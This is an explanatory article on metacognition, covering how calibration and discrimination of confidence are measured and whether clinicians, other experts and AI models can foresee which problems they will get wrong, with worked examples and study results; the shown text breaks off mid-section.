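# Can Experts and AI Models Predict Their Own Failures, and Should Work Be Divided on That Basis?

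## What would it mean to know which problems you will fail?

A self-prediction is a person's or AI model's estimate of its own chance of getting a particular problem right. A doctor makes one when she says she is 80% sure of a diagnosis, as does a language model when it attaches "80%" to an answer. Psychologists have studied human self-prediction for more than a century and now call the subject metacognition, which roughly means knowledge about one's own knowledge. Weather forecasters developed much of the math for scoring these predictions, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed from both fields. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) quotes an early psychologist, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rise together but that confidence is "not a reliable index of accuracy". Later research has largely supported his findings.

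When a person and an AI model can both do a kind of task, someone has to decide who gets each item. An obvious scheme is for each party to keep the items it will probably get right and pass on the rest. Passing a task to the other party, which then answers alone, is called delegation, and the rule for deciding who gets each item is called a routing rule. The scheme requires each party to predict which items it will fail. An expert who knows only that he fails three problems in ten cannot tell which three to pass on.

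### Before, after and overall

People use the word "confidence" for three different judgements. The first is a forecast, made before you attempt a problem, of how likely you are to solve it. The second is confidence in the narrower sense, which is how likely you think the answer you just gave is to be right. The third is an estimate of your overall score on a set of problems.

Delegation usually requires a forecast made before the task is attempted, because the point of handing a task over is to spare the first party the work. When an attempt takes very little effort, as with a model that answers in seconds, one can let the model answer and then check its confidence. Research on people mostly measures confidence after they answer. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy found that about 74% of the studies of people overestimating their own performance measured how sure participants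 were that they had got a specific problem right.

Confidence ratings given after answering can't simply be treated as forecasts, because by then a person knows how long the answer took and how easily it came. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) compared the two judgements in the same people on the same task. In each of 200 trials, 39 participants saw two circles of dots and said which held more. They rated their confidence after every choice, and before every fifth trial they also forecast whether they would get it right. The ratings separated right choices from wrong ones to a useful degree, but the forecasts did no better than chance. Participants were about equally overconfident in both, and those who overrated themselves in one tended to do so in the other.

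Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, found much the same with 26 people who had to detect a striped patch on a screen. When a participant's confidence after a trial was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct response were about 1.8 times as high. For forecasts the figure was 1.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from no relation. But participants whose forecasts were higher on average also scored higher on average, so the forecasts held some information about which people would do well, though little, if any, about which trials would go well.

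In both experiments, participants made the forecast before they had seen the item, and the researchers held difficulty constant for each person, so participants had hardly any information to base it on. An expert deciding whether to take a case has at least read the file. *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016) reports an experiment closer to that situation. Participants worked on an anagram for 20 seconds and then judged whether a word on the screen was its solution. One group rated their confidence after responding, and another rated it before seeing the word. Among the 86 people analysed, each step up a four-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a correct response by about 1.9 in the first group and about 1.3 in the second (calculated from the regression coefficients). Time with the problem therefore makes forecasting possible, though it is still harder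 than judging an answer already given.

An estimate of one's overall score differs from confidence in single answers. If a student thinks he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three, he has overestimated his score, but this doesn't show which questions he misjudged. Averaging his confidence in each answer doesn't give the same number as his overall estimate, either. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed a theory of how people form confidence. The theory made a new prediction, supported by two experiments, that confidence in single answers would differ systematically from estimates of how many answers are right. Fleming and Lau also point out that a single overall rating can't show why a person rates her memory far too highly. She may be reluctant to admit to a poor performance, or she may be truly unaware of it.

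### Three experts with the same score

Suppose that three experts each take on 100 problems and each get 70 right. Before every problem they forecast their chance of success.

- Expert A says 70% every time.
- Expert B says 90% on 60 problems, of which she gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which she gets 16 right.
- Expert C groups the problems as B does and has the same successes, but says 99% where B says 90%, and 70% where B says 40%.

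Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against stated confidence, and perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. A's curve is a single point on the diagonal, and B's is two points on it. C's two points lie below it, because she is right 90% of the time when she says 99%, and 40% of the time when she says 70%.

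The crudest summary of such a curve is average confidence minus the share correct, the statistic that Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, uses for overconfidence. (It tends to be larger on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.) C's average confidence is 87.4%, so she is overconfident by 17.4 points. The trouble with this statistic is that too much confidence in one place can cancel too little in another. Machine-learning researchers therefore prefer the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

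calibration error = Σ (nⱼ/N) × |fⱼ − cⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of the N answers that fall in bin j, fⱼ is their average confidence, and cⱼ is the share that are right. This gives 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.174 for C and zero for A and B.

The measured calibration error can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Suppose someone states 60% confidence on half the problems and gets 80% of them right, then states 80% on the other half and gets 60% right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the error is 0.20. With one bin for all the answers, the error is zero because average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, even though this person did worse on the problems they were more confident about.

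Expert A benefits from the same leniency. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping the cases: a predictor is calibrated if its confidence equals the average rate within each group. If all cases are in one group, a predictor can pass by always giving the overall average, and the paper calls this the weakest form of calibration. If A succeeds and fails on the same problems as B, he is perfectly calibrated in this sense even though his 70% is 20 points too low on the first 60 problems and 30 points too high on the rest.

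### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures both how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates and how well they separate the problems an expert will get right from those the expert will get wrong. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. If the true chance of success is s and the expert states p, the expected score is (p − s)² + s(1 − s). This is smallest when p equals s, so experts do best by stating the probability they believe. Fleming and colleagues paid their participants by a lottery rule with the same property, so participants could expect to earn less if they misstated a forecast.

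When each distinct stated probability forms its own group, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration − resolution

Uncertainty is c(1 − c), where c is the expert's overall share of right answers. All three experts have c = 0.7, so their uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Calibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps (fⱼ − cⱼ)², so lower is better. Resolution is the weighted average of (cⱼ − c)², which measures how far the groups' success rates are from the overall rate. B's resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. A has only one group, whose success rate is the overall rate, so his resolution is zero.

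Discrimination is how well confidence separates the problems one gets right from those one gets wrong, whatever numbers one uses. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them the right answer has the higher confidence. Another 708 are ties. That comes to 1,650 out of 2,100, or about 0.79. (Machine-learning papers also use the AUROC for how well a classifier tells, say, sick patients from healthy ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns against confusing the two.)

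| Expert | Calibration error | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.174 | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

C, who is badly overconfident, still gets a better Brier score than A, who is perfectly calibrated. Fleming and Lau also imagine someone who gets 60% of a quiz right and says she is 90% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one. Her AUROC is a perfect 1, because anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out all her mistakes, but her Brier score is about 0.26, worse than the 0.24 she would have got by saying 60% throughout. So a Brier score reported without its parts is a poor guide to whether someone's confidence could help to divide up work.

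### Which problems to hand over

Say that 40 of the 100 problems have to go to someone else. A's forecasts are no help in choosing them. He may as well draw lots, and on average 12 of his 30 failures will be among the 40. B hands over the problems she marked 40%, and 24 of her 30 failures go with them. (Whether she should hand them over at all depends also on how the recipient would do on those same problems.)

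C could hand over the same 40 problems and avoid the same 24 failures, provided that somebody reads her numbers as a ranking. Her numbers are misleading if read literally. She never says less than 70%, so a rule that handed over every problem with less than an even chance of success would take none from her. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for machines: with poor calibration the user misinterprets the confidence score, and with zero sensitivity (the psychologists' word for discrimination) the score contains no information.

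C's fault is easy to correct. Her record shows that "99%" has meant 90% and "70%" has meant 40%, so rescaling her confidence just means replacing each stated figure with the observed one. Her calibration error then falls to zero, her Brier score falls from 0.19 to 0.15, and her forecasts are, for practical purposes, the same as B's. Her AUROC stays at 0.79 because it depends only on the order of her forecasts, which the relabelling doesn't change. *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts it as a key advantage of the AUROC that it isn't affected by an observer's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

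The correction works only if the next hundred problems resemble the last hundred. If C moves on to harder ones, she may be right only 75% of the time when she says "99%", and the old correction will be wrong. Rescaling can also do harm when it merges confidence levels. If both of C's numbers are changed to 70%, her calibration becomes perfect, but her AUROC drops to 0.5 and her predictions become the same as A's. Someone who checks only the calibration error would miss this drop.

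A gives every problem the same number, so relabelling that number cannot help him tell which problems he will fail. To do better, he would have to notice something about the problems that he now misses or ignores. Training can sometimes produce this kind of improvement in AI models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports on models whose confidence initially ranked their answers only weakly, one of them with an AUROC of 0.601. After training on yes-or-no judgements about their own answers, all of them reached about 0.75. Rescaling their confidence could not have produced this gain, because it would have left the ranking unchanged.

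### When the task itself is harder

Comparing two experts' AUROCs is a fair test of who better judges their own answers only if their tasks are about equally hard. Someone who guesses blindly between two options gets half the answers right by luck, and no amount of introspection could sort the lucky ones from the rest. As the evidence becomes clearer, the person has more to base their confidence on, and the AUROC rises even if their insight has not changed. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on existing data and found that the AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations between the hardest and the easiest versions of a task.

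Psychologists' preferred remedy is a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which expresses how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart, in units of the noise in their perception. Someone who used all the evidence behind their answers when rating their confidence would produce a pattern of ratings predictable from their d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an ideal rater would need to produce the ratings the person actually gave. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the person's metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was not reflected in the confidence ratings. In Rahnev's data, raw meta-d′ depended on difficulty as strongly as the AUROC did, but dividing by d′ made the measure nearly independent of difficulty, with a slight overcorrection.

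Efficiency is the right measure of how well a person or model monitors itself, but it is less clearly the right one for dividing up work. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review, argues that of two models with equal calibration error, the more accurate but less efficient one would do worse in a system that acts only on high-confidence answers, but this does not follow in general. A model with a d′ of 3 and an efficiency of 0.7 has a meta-d′ of 2.1, while one with a d′ of 1 and perfect efficiency has a meta-d′ of 1. The first makes fewer mistakes, and its confidence also better separates them from its correct answers. Routing depends on how well the available confidence ratings identify failures, and plain AUROC on the actual mix of tasks comes closer to measuring that. Meta-d′ is also suited mainly to tasks with two possible answers, and few of the problems experts are paid to solve are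 like that.

All these measures need a lot of data. When Rahnev scored people separately on their odd and even trials, the two scores correlated at only 0.42 on average with samples of 50 trials, but at 0.86 with 100. Scores from different days agreed much less, and for the efficiency ratio the correlation reached only 0.42 even with 400 trials. These were simple laboratory tasks, with one kind of stimulus and hundreds of repetitions. To find out whether a specialist can foresee her own failures, a hospital would need at least a hundred of her cases, each with a forecast she wrote down before she began.

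## How well do human experts predict their own errors?

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies in which clinicians or medical students stated how sure they were of a diagnosis. They found little sign of good calibration at any level of experience, with too much confidence in some studies and too little in others. But only 33 of these studies analysed calibration. Another 24 recorded both confidence and accuracy without analysing how well they matched, and 20 did not measure accuracy, mostly because nobody yet knew the correct diagnosis. Only 11 studies examined discrimination, by comparing clinicians' confidence in their right and wrong diagnoses, although it matters more than calibration for deciding which cases to pass on.

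### Doctors on easy and hard cases

An experiment published in 2013 tested how well doctors' confidence in their diagnoses matched their accuracy. The researchers recruited 118 American general internists through an online community for physicians and asked each to diagnose two easier and two harder cases from written descriptions of patients. The doctors received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general tests and definitive tests. After each stage, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

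The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If a rating of 7.2 is read as 72%, which is only roughly fair, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a later study of dermatological diagnosis, reports that the researchers had expected confidence to drop along with accuracy.

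The doctors' requests were a little more encouraging. Before they saw the definitive tests, they could request further tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. More confident doctors requested fewer tests, which is dangerous when the confidence is misplaced. But doctors asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they may have noticed that something was unusual without lowering their stated confidence much.

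In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, physiotherapists diagnosed three virtual patients and rated their confidence out of 100. In the easy case, 94.5% chose the same diagnosis, and confidence averaged 75.7. In the medium case, only 44.1% chose the most popular diagnosis, so at most 44.1% can have been right if each case had a single correct diagnosis, yet confidence averaged 61.9. In the difficult case, at most 41.7% can have been right by the same reasoning, and confidence averaged 62.6. The physiotherapists rated the difficult case harder than the medium one (55.0 against 48.8) but were no less confident about it, so a person can recognise that a problem is harder without becoming less sure of the answer.

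*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports average confidence and accuracy for each of seven cases. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%, while average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale. Confidence tended to be higher on the cases with higher accuracy (the correlation across the seven cases, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.66), so as a group the respondents had some sense of which cases were harder. But confidence varied far more between respondents than between cases. The standard deviation on any one case was about 2.7 points, and people who were confident about one case were usually confident about the rest. A rating of 8 therefore reflects the dentist's general confidence more than the difficulty of the case. If a clinic told all its dentists to refer every case they rated below 6, the less confident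 dentists would refer many cases and the more confident ones very few, regardless of their actual error rates.

### Can doctors tell which of their diagnoses are wrong?

All of these results compare averages, so they can't show whether a particular doctor is less sure when she is wrong. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* comes closer to testing this. Physicians in that study diagnosed 60 cases correctly and 51 incorrectly, and their median confidence was 8 out of 10 in both groups. Ratings for the wrong diagnoses ran slightly lower (6 to 9, against 7 to 9 for the right ones), but confidence was still a very weak guide to whether a diagnosis was right.

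Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, measured calibration and discrimination. Nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists looked at 50 clinical photographs. For each photograph, they picked one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%, and chose whether to do nothing, order further tests, request a consultation or begin treatment.

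This study measures discrimination with gamma. Like the AUROC, gamma compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but it leaves out pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer did. Guessing would therefore give a gamma of about zero, compared with an AUROC of about 0.5.

| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Gamma, confidence and correctness | Gamma, confidence and decision to act |
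|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified dermatologists | 6.3 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Residents | 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Medical students | 14.8 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

A gamma of 0.35 means that the right answer had the higher confidence in about two thirds of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, excluding ties. Suppose a dermatologist has diagnosed one patient correctly and another incorrectly, and can refer one of them to a colleague. If she refers the one she is less sure about, she will pick the misdiagnosed patient about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. For the students, the figure is barely above half.

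The dermatologists and residents did not differ significantly in overconfidence or discrimination, but they did differ in the last column, which measures how closely confidence matched the choice between doing nothing and taking action. This matters for delegation because a doctor who senses that she may be wrong must also act on it. Helm and colleagues cite a similar study in which pathologists with better discrimination were more likely to seek a second opinion or take another further step when their diagnosis was wrong.

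Response time also helped predict accuracy. Board-certified dermatologists were right about 80% of the time on their fastest answers and 50% on their slowest. A clinic could record response times without asking doctors how confident they felt.

The figures may somewhat overstate discrimination, because the researchers required participants to vary their confidence ratings. Someone like Expert A, who says 70% every time, would have been excluded. But good discrimination was also harder because participants saw only a photograph, with no patient history, and a blind guess was right one time in three. The most worrying errors involved the ten melanomas. In 12.1% of judgements about them, the participant missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing, so the patient would not have been referred.

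In *AI calls the bluff*, a smaller study from radiology, one radiologist classified images of breast lesions as benign or malignant and got 65% right. The radiologist's mean confidence, calculated from the published counts and averages, was about 3.4 for correct classifications and 3.1 for incorrect ones. Ratings within each category had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.1, so confidence in correct and incorrect classifications overlapped heavily.

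Discrimination is poor partly because confidence responds to things that have little to do with being right. Aiyer and colleagues describe research in which extra patient information made clinicians more confident even though it had no diagnostic value. They also found that clinicians have trouble ignoring a diagnosis suggested early on. Something similar may have happened in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, where radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them after seeing an AI system's output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No comparison group reread the images without AI, so the increase may have come from the second look alone.

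### Too few cases, and the wrong mix

Doctors' confidence seems to match their accuracy much better on ordinary work. In *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, residents' final diagnoses agreed with the senior physician's in 51 of 55 cases, and the residents gave most of their final diagnoses the highest rating, "practically certain". Agreement is a weaker standard than a confirmed diagnosis, since both doctors may be wrong, but if the residents were right about nine times in ten, their near-certainty seems reasonable. Choosing hard cases can by itself make people look overconfident, so the internists' 58-point gap doesn't show how overconfident they are in a normal week.

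Another problem is the small number of cases per doctor. Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, ran one of the larger experiments, with 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. They wrote detailed synopses of 36 difficult cases, but each person diagnosed only nine. Someone who gets four right and five wrong provides 20 pairs of a right and a wrong answer from which to estimate discrimination. The internists in the vignette experiment had four cases each, which give at most four pairs, while Expert B's 100 problems gave 2,100. Researchers can pool small samples to describe a profession, but not to find out which doctors know their own limits. Even Helm and colleagues' 50 images per person are fewer than the hundred or so needed according to Rahnev's results.

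The scoring rule can also change the result. Friedman and colleagues counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the physician's list. A doctor who lists five diseases is more likely to get credit than one who lists only one, but if she rates her confidence in each, at most one of the five ratings is for the correct diagnosis. According to Aiyer and colleagues, 24 of the 77 studies let participants give several diagnoses. Some of these studies asked about confidence in each diagnosis, and others asked about confidence in the list as a whole.

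Only five of the 77 studies recorded confidence before the final diagnosis. The rest can help to show when a doctor should ask for a second opinion on finished work, but they are much less useful for deciding which cases she should delegate beforehand. People found that advance judgement harder in the experiments with dots and anagrams. Most of the studies (57%) also used written vignettes. In one comparison, nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper, so even the direction of the error in real wards is hard to infer.

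### Do experts know their limits better than novices?

The delegation literature calls knowing what one knows and does not know metaknowledge. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were better calibrated because they were less overconfident overall. The results for discrimination were mixed. Experts were more confident than non-experts when they were right, but at least as confident when they were wrong. Their resolution, the discrimination term in the Brier score, was low and similar to that of non-experts.

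The experts' lower overconfidence is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, attributes the lower overconfidence in a summary to the experts getting more answers right. Suppose an expert and a layman are both 80% confident on average, and the expert gets 75% right while the layman gets 55%. The expert is overconfident by 5 points and the layman by 25, even if neither can tell at all which of their answers are wrong.

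Comparing raw resolution is somewhat unfair to experts, though. Resolution can never exceed the uncertainty term, c(1 − c), which shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. The maximum is about 0.19 for someone who gets 75% right and 0.25 for someone who gets 55% right, so if two such people have equal resolution, the more accurate one is closer to their maximum. Adjusting for this doesn't make the expert's mistakes easier to catch. When experts are as sure of their errors as novices are of theirs, a rule that refers every answer below a fixed level of confidence will probably miss at least as large a share of the experts' errors as of the novices'.

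In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested calibration with ranges instead of single answers. They asked 43 information-technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego 40 questions. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure.

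A perfectly calibrated person's ranges would contain the true figure nine times in ten. On questions about percentages, experts' ranges did so 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% for experts and 36% for novices. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, so they did know more. On the percentage questions, however, they also gave narrower ranges, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit and left them about as overconfident as the novices.

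People who consult experts don't seem to expect this. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts to capture the true value 75% of the time and novices 48%, which was roughly right for novices but far too high for experts.

The hit rate measures only calibration, since every range is given with the same 90% confidence. The widths may still show which estimates to trust. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research by Yaniv and Foster in which people gave narrower ranges when their midpoints were closer to the truth. A manager with 40 such estimates and time to check ten might therefore start with the widest, even though she shouldn't believe the stated 90% for any of them.

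On questions that most people get wrong, those who answer incorrectly can be slightly more confident than those who answer correctly. In *Vox Peritorum*, Grüning and Krueger (2022) reanalysed 6,270 judgements by 97 people. Twenty-five of the people were dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and the others answered true-or-false quiz questions. On items that most people got right, confidence averaged 79% for right answers and 68% for wrong ones. On items that most people got wrong, it averaged 71% for right answers and 73% for wrong ones. Grüning and Krueger treat people who are right when most others are wrong as the likeliest experts, so their definition of expertise already depends on accuracy. Most of the judgements also came from laypeople, so the results don't show how well dermatologists in particular can predict their own errors. But the pattern suggests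 that people feel confident in an answer partly because most people would find it plausible. An expert may therefore feel no less confident than usual when she makes a mistake that most of her colleagues would also make.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

In research on judgement, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Some experts do much better. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which it rained 90% of the time when meteorologists had given a 90% chance of rain. They also cite Keren's 1987 study of experienced bridge players and a later study of people who bet on horses. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated.

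A chance of rain is a prediction about the weather, but it also implies one about how often the forecaster will be right. Someone who gives a 90% chance of rain would bet on rain and expect to win nine out of ten such bets.

These results measure calibration. Expert A was also perfectly calibrated, but only by giving every problem the same probability. A forecaster who is calibrated when she says 90% must also be able to discriminate, because she has to identify the days on which rain is nearly certain.

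Larrick and Feiler give two reasons why forecasters and bridge players predict their own errors well when so many other experts do not. One is that they get prompt, clear feedback. A weather forecaster makes a prediction, learns within a day whether it rained, and repeats this for years. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such learning environments "kind", and calls those with distorted, ambiguous or delayed feedback "wicked". Emergency physicians work in a wicked environment. They see how a patient does over the next few hours but often don't learn what happens later, and by then other doctors' treatment has affected the outcome. Managers see how the people they hired turn out, but never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

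The other reason is that weather is predictable from a limited set of signs, such as air pressure and wind, while each political crisis has few close precedents. Feedback cannot teach anyone to predict random outcomes, such as the toss of a fair coin.

Comparing professions can't easily separate the two explanations, because weather forecasting offers both prompt feedback and reliable signs, while political forecasting offers neither. Medicine might help, since Larrick and Feiler class medical problems as predictable, which would leave poor feedback as the main obstacle. But the physicians' results come largely from selected vignettes and the weather forecasters' from their daily work, so this difference could also explain the gap between them.

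In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned the actual results afterwards. Their predictions were overconfident, even though they knew how skilled they were relative to other players and remembered their past performance without bias. So prompt, repeated feedback doesn't by itself prevent overconfidence, even in a game whose experienced players can be very well calibrated.

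One likely reason for the contrast is that these players were predicting a whole session, while Keren's put probabilities on the outcome of single deals. Since a session contains many deals, a player has far more practice with deals than with sessions. Hope may also influence a player's predictions about her whole session more than her predictions about a single deal. If so, an expert might learn to judge single cases well and still be unrealistic about her overall success rate.

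### Training people to judge themselves

Feedback does help when researchers provide it deliberately. Aiyer and colleagues found two studies in which feedback during training improved the calibration of diagnostic confidence. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional auditors received detailed instruction in stating probabilities and could revise their answers. The auditors' 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time, far better than the usual result. The experiment had no untrained group, so this result might be due to the instruction, the chance to revise, or the auditors' experience with accounts.

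Advice without feedback has worked less well. In the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, neither a general request to reflect on the diagnosis nor an educational course seemed to improve accuracy and calibration. Asking clinicians to consider alternative diagnoses improved both. Prompting them to look for "red flags", or signs of serious illness, made them more confident on simpler cases but no more accurate. *Effects of deliberate reflection* cites an older review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who concluded that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

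*Effects of deliberate reflection* proposes that doctors need the same knowledge to judge a diagnosis as to make it. If this is true, a doctor who lacks the knowledge to recognise a rare disease also lacks the knowledge to doubt her diagnosis of a common one. This would explain the very high confidence on cases that almost everyone gets wrong. But the evidence for a general link between knowledge and calibration is weak. Aiyer and colleagues cite one study in which medical students' calibration improved with years of education but not with their scores on tests of medical knowledge, and another in which residents' knowledge was not directly associated with calibration. Calibration may depend on knowledge of the particular disease, which a general test would hardly measure.

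There is also reason to expect training to improve calibration more easily than discrimination. A doctor who tallies how often she is right can correct her stated confidence, much as rescaling corrected Expert C's, without getting better at telling which of her diagnoses are wrong. To improve at that, she has to learn which features of a case are associated with her mistakes. By about 1980 psychologists had made moderate progress in improving people's calibration, but nobody had managed to make people more sensitive to the difficulty of the task.

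That also limits how far the training is likely to transfer. A correction learned on routine patients will fail in a clinic that receives the cases other doctors couldn't solve, just as Expert C's would fail on harder problems. Larrick and Feiler report that expert skill carries over very little from one field to another, so feedback from one kind of case may be a poor guide to another. A hospital that wanted its specialists to refer the right patients would do best to give them feedback on the kinds of patient they see, including what happened to those they had felt sure about and sent home.

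## Why does confidence fall less than accuracy as problems get harder?

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people answering general-knowledge questions were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. The usual test offers two possible answers, so confidence runs from 50% for a guess to 100%. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) puts the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence in the 1977 results at about 75% of answers correct, while *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) puts it at about 80%.

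The 1977 study counted a question as easy if many of its participants got it right. This exaggerates the effect, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later acknowledged, because lucky guesses can make a question look easy. So in their 1980 experiment they sorted the questions by expected difficulty in advance. The 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first. The researchers assumed that a question would be harder when the two numbers being compared were closer together. Participants got 81.4% of the "easy" half correct and 57.8% of the "hard" half.

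They measured how much confidence changed with accuracy by dividing the change in average confidence between the two halves by the change in accuracy. A score of 1 means that confidence fell exactly as much as accuracy, and a score of 0 means that confidence was the same on both halves.

| Group | Share correct | Average confidence | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | 68.4% | 74.1% | 0.37 |
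| 15 people trained earlier with feedback on their calibration | 66.7% | 64.8% | 0.30 |
| 8 people who had read the research on overconfidence | 75.0% | 68.2% | 0.60 |

The eight well-read participants, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, tried so hard not to be overconfident that they ended up underconfident. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the others, but their sensitivity was still well below 1. The trained group's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but the group was no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group.

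Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took this as an error of judgement: people don't adjust their confidence enough when the task changes. Other researchers proposed that this happens because people mostly recall evidence for the answer they have already chosen. Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that people respond to how striking the evidence is and neglect how reliable it is. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested a milder fault, that people may sense fairly well which answers are right but put the wrong numbers on that feeling. In an 11-session training programme, almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, as one would expect if people were only learning to shift their numbers.

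### A perfectly calibrated expert who shows the effect

The effect can also appear without any error of judgement. Suppose Expert D answers 400 questions. Half are easy, and she gets 90% of those right. The other half are hard, and she gets 50% right. She can't see directly which are which, but she has a cue that correctly indicates whether a question is easy or hard 75% of the time.

When the cue indicates an easy question, there is still a one in four chance that the question is hard. Her chance of success is therefore 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, which is the confidence she reports. When the cue indicates a hard question, the same calculation gives 60%.

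| | D says 80% | D says 60% | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy questions | 150 (135 right) | 50 (45 right) | 75% | 90% |
| 200 hard questions | 50 (25 right) | 150 (75 right) | 65% | 50% |
| All 400 | 200 (160 right) | 200 (120 right) | 70% | 70% |

D is perfectly calibrated. She is right on 160 of the 200 questions where she says 80%, and on 120 of the 200 where she says 60%. But if a psychologist sorts the questions by their true difficulty, which D didn't know, she looks underconfident by 15 points on the easy ones and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. Her confidence falls 10 points from easy to hard while her accuracy falls 40, so her sensitivity is 0.25, lower than that of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants. She couldn't do better by saying 90% and 50% instead, because she would be wrong too often when she said 90%.

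In this example, a cue that is right with probability q gives a sensitivity of (2q − 1)². The cue must be right about 80% of the time to give a sensitivity of 0.37, and about 89% of the time to give 0.60, so even fairly good cues produce a large hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff noted that the effect would follow if the ease of a question was more closely related to accuracy than to confidence. They also doubted that people have any sense of difficulty beyond their general feeling of uncertainty about the answer.

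A noisy cue can't explain all of their data, though. D's average confidence over all 400 questions equals her accuracy, but the untrained participants' average confidence was nearly six points higher than their accuracy. They also said they were completely certain of 22.4% of their answers, and only 85% of those were right.

### Questions chosen to mislead

One explanation for the remaining overconfidence is that researchers choose unusually misleading questions. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, someone asked which of two German cities is larger first tries to remember the populations. If that fails, they look for a cue, such as whether only one of the cities has a team in the top football league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with a team was larger in 91% of such pairs in the 1988/89 season. A person who has learned this from experience will choose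 the city with the team and be about 91% confident.

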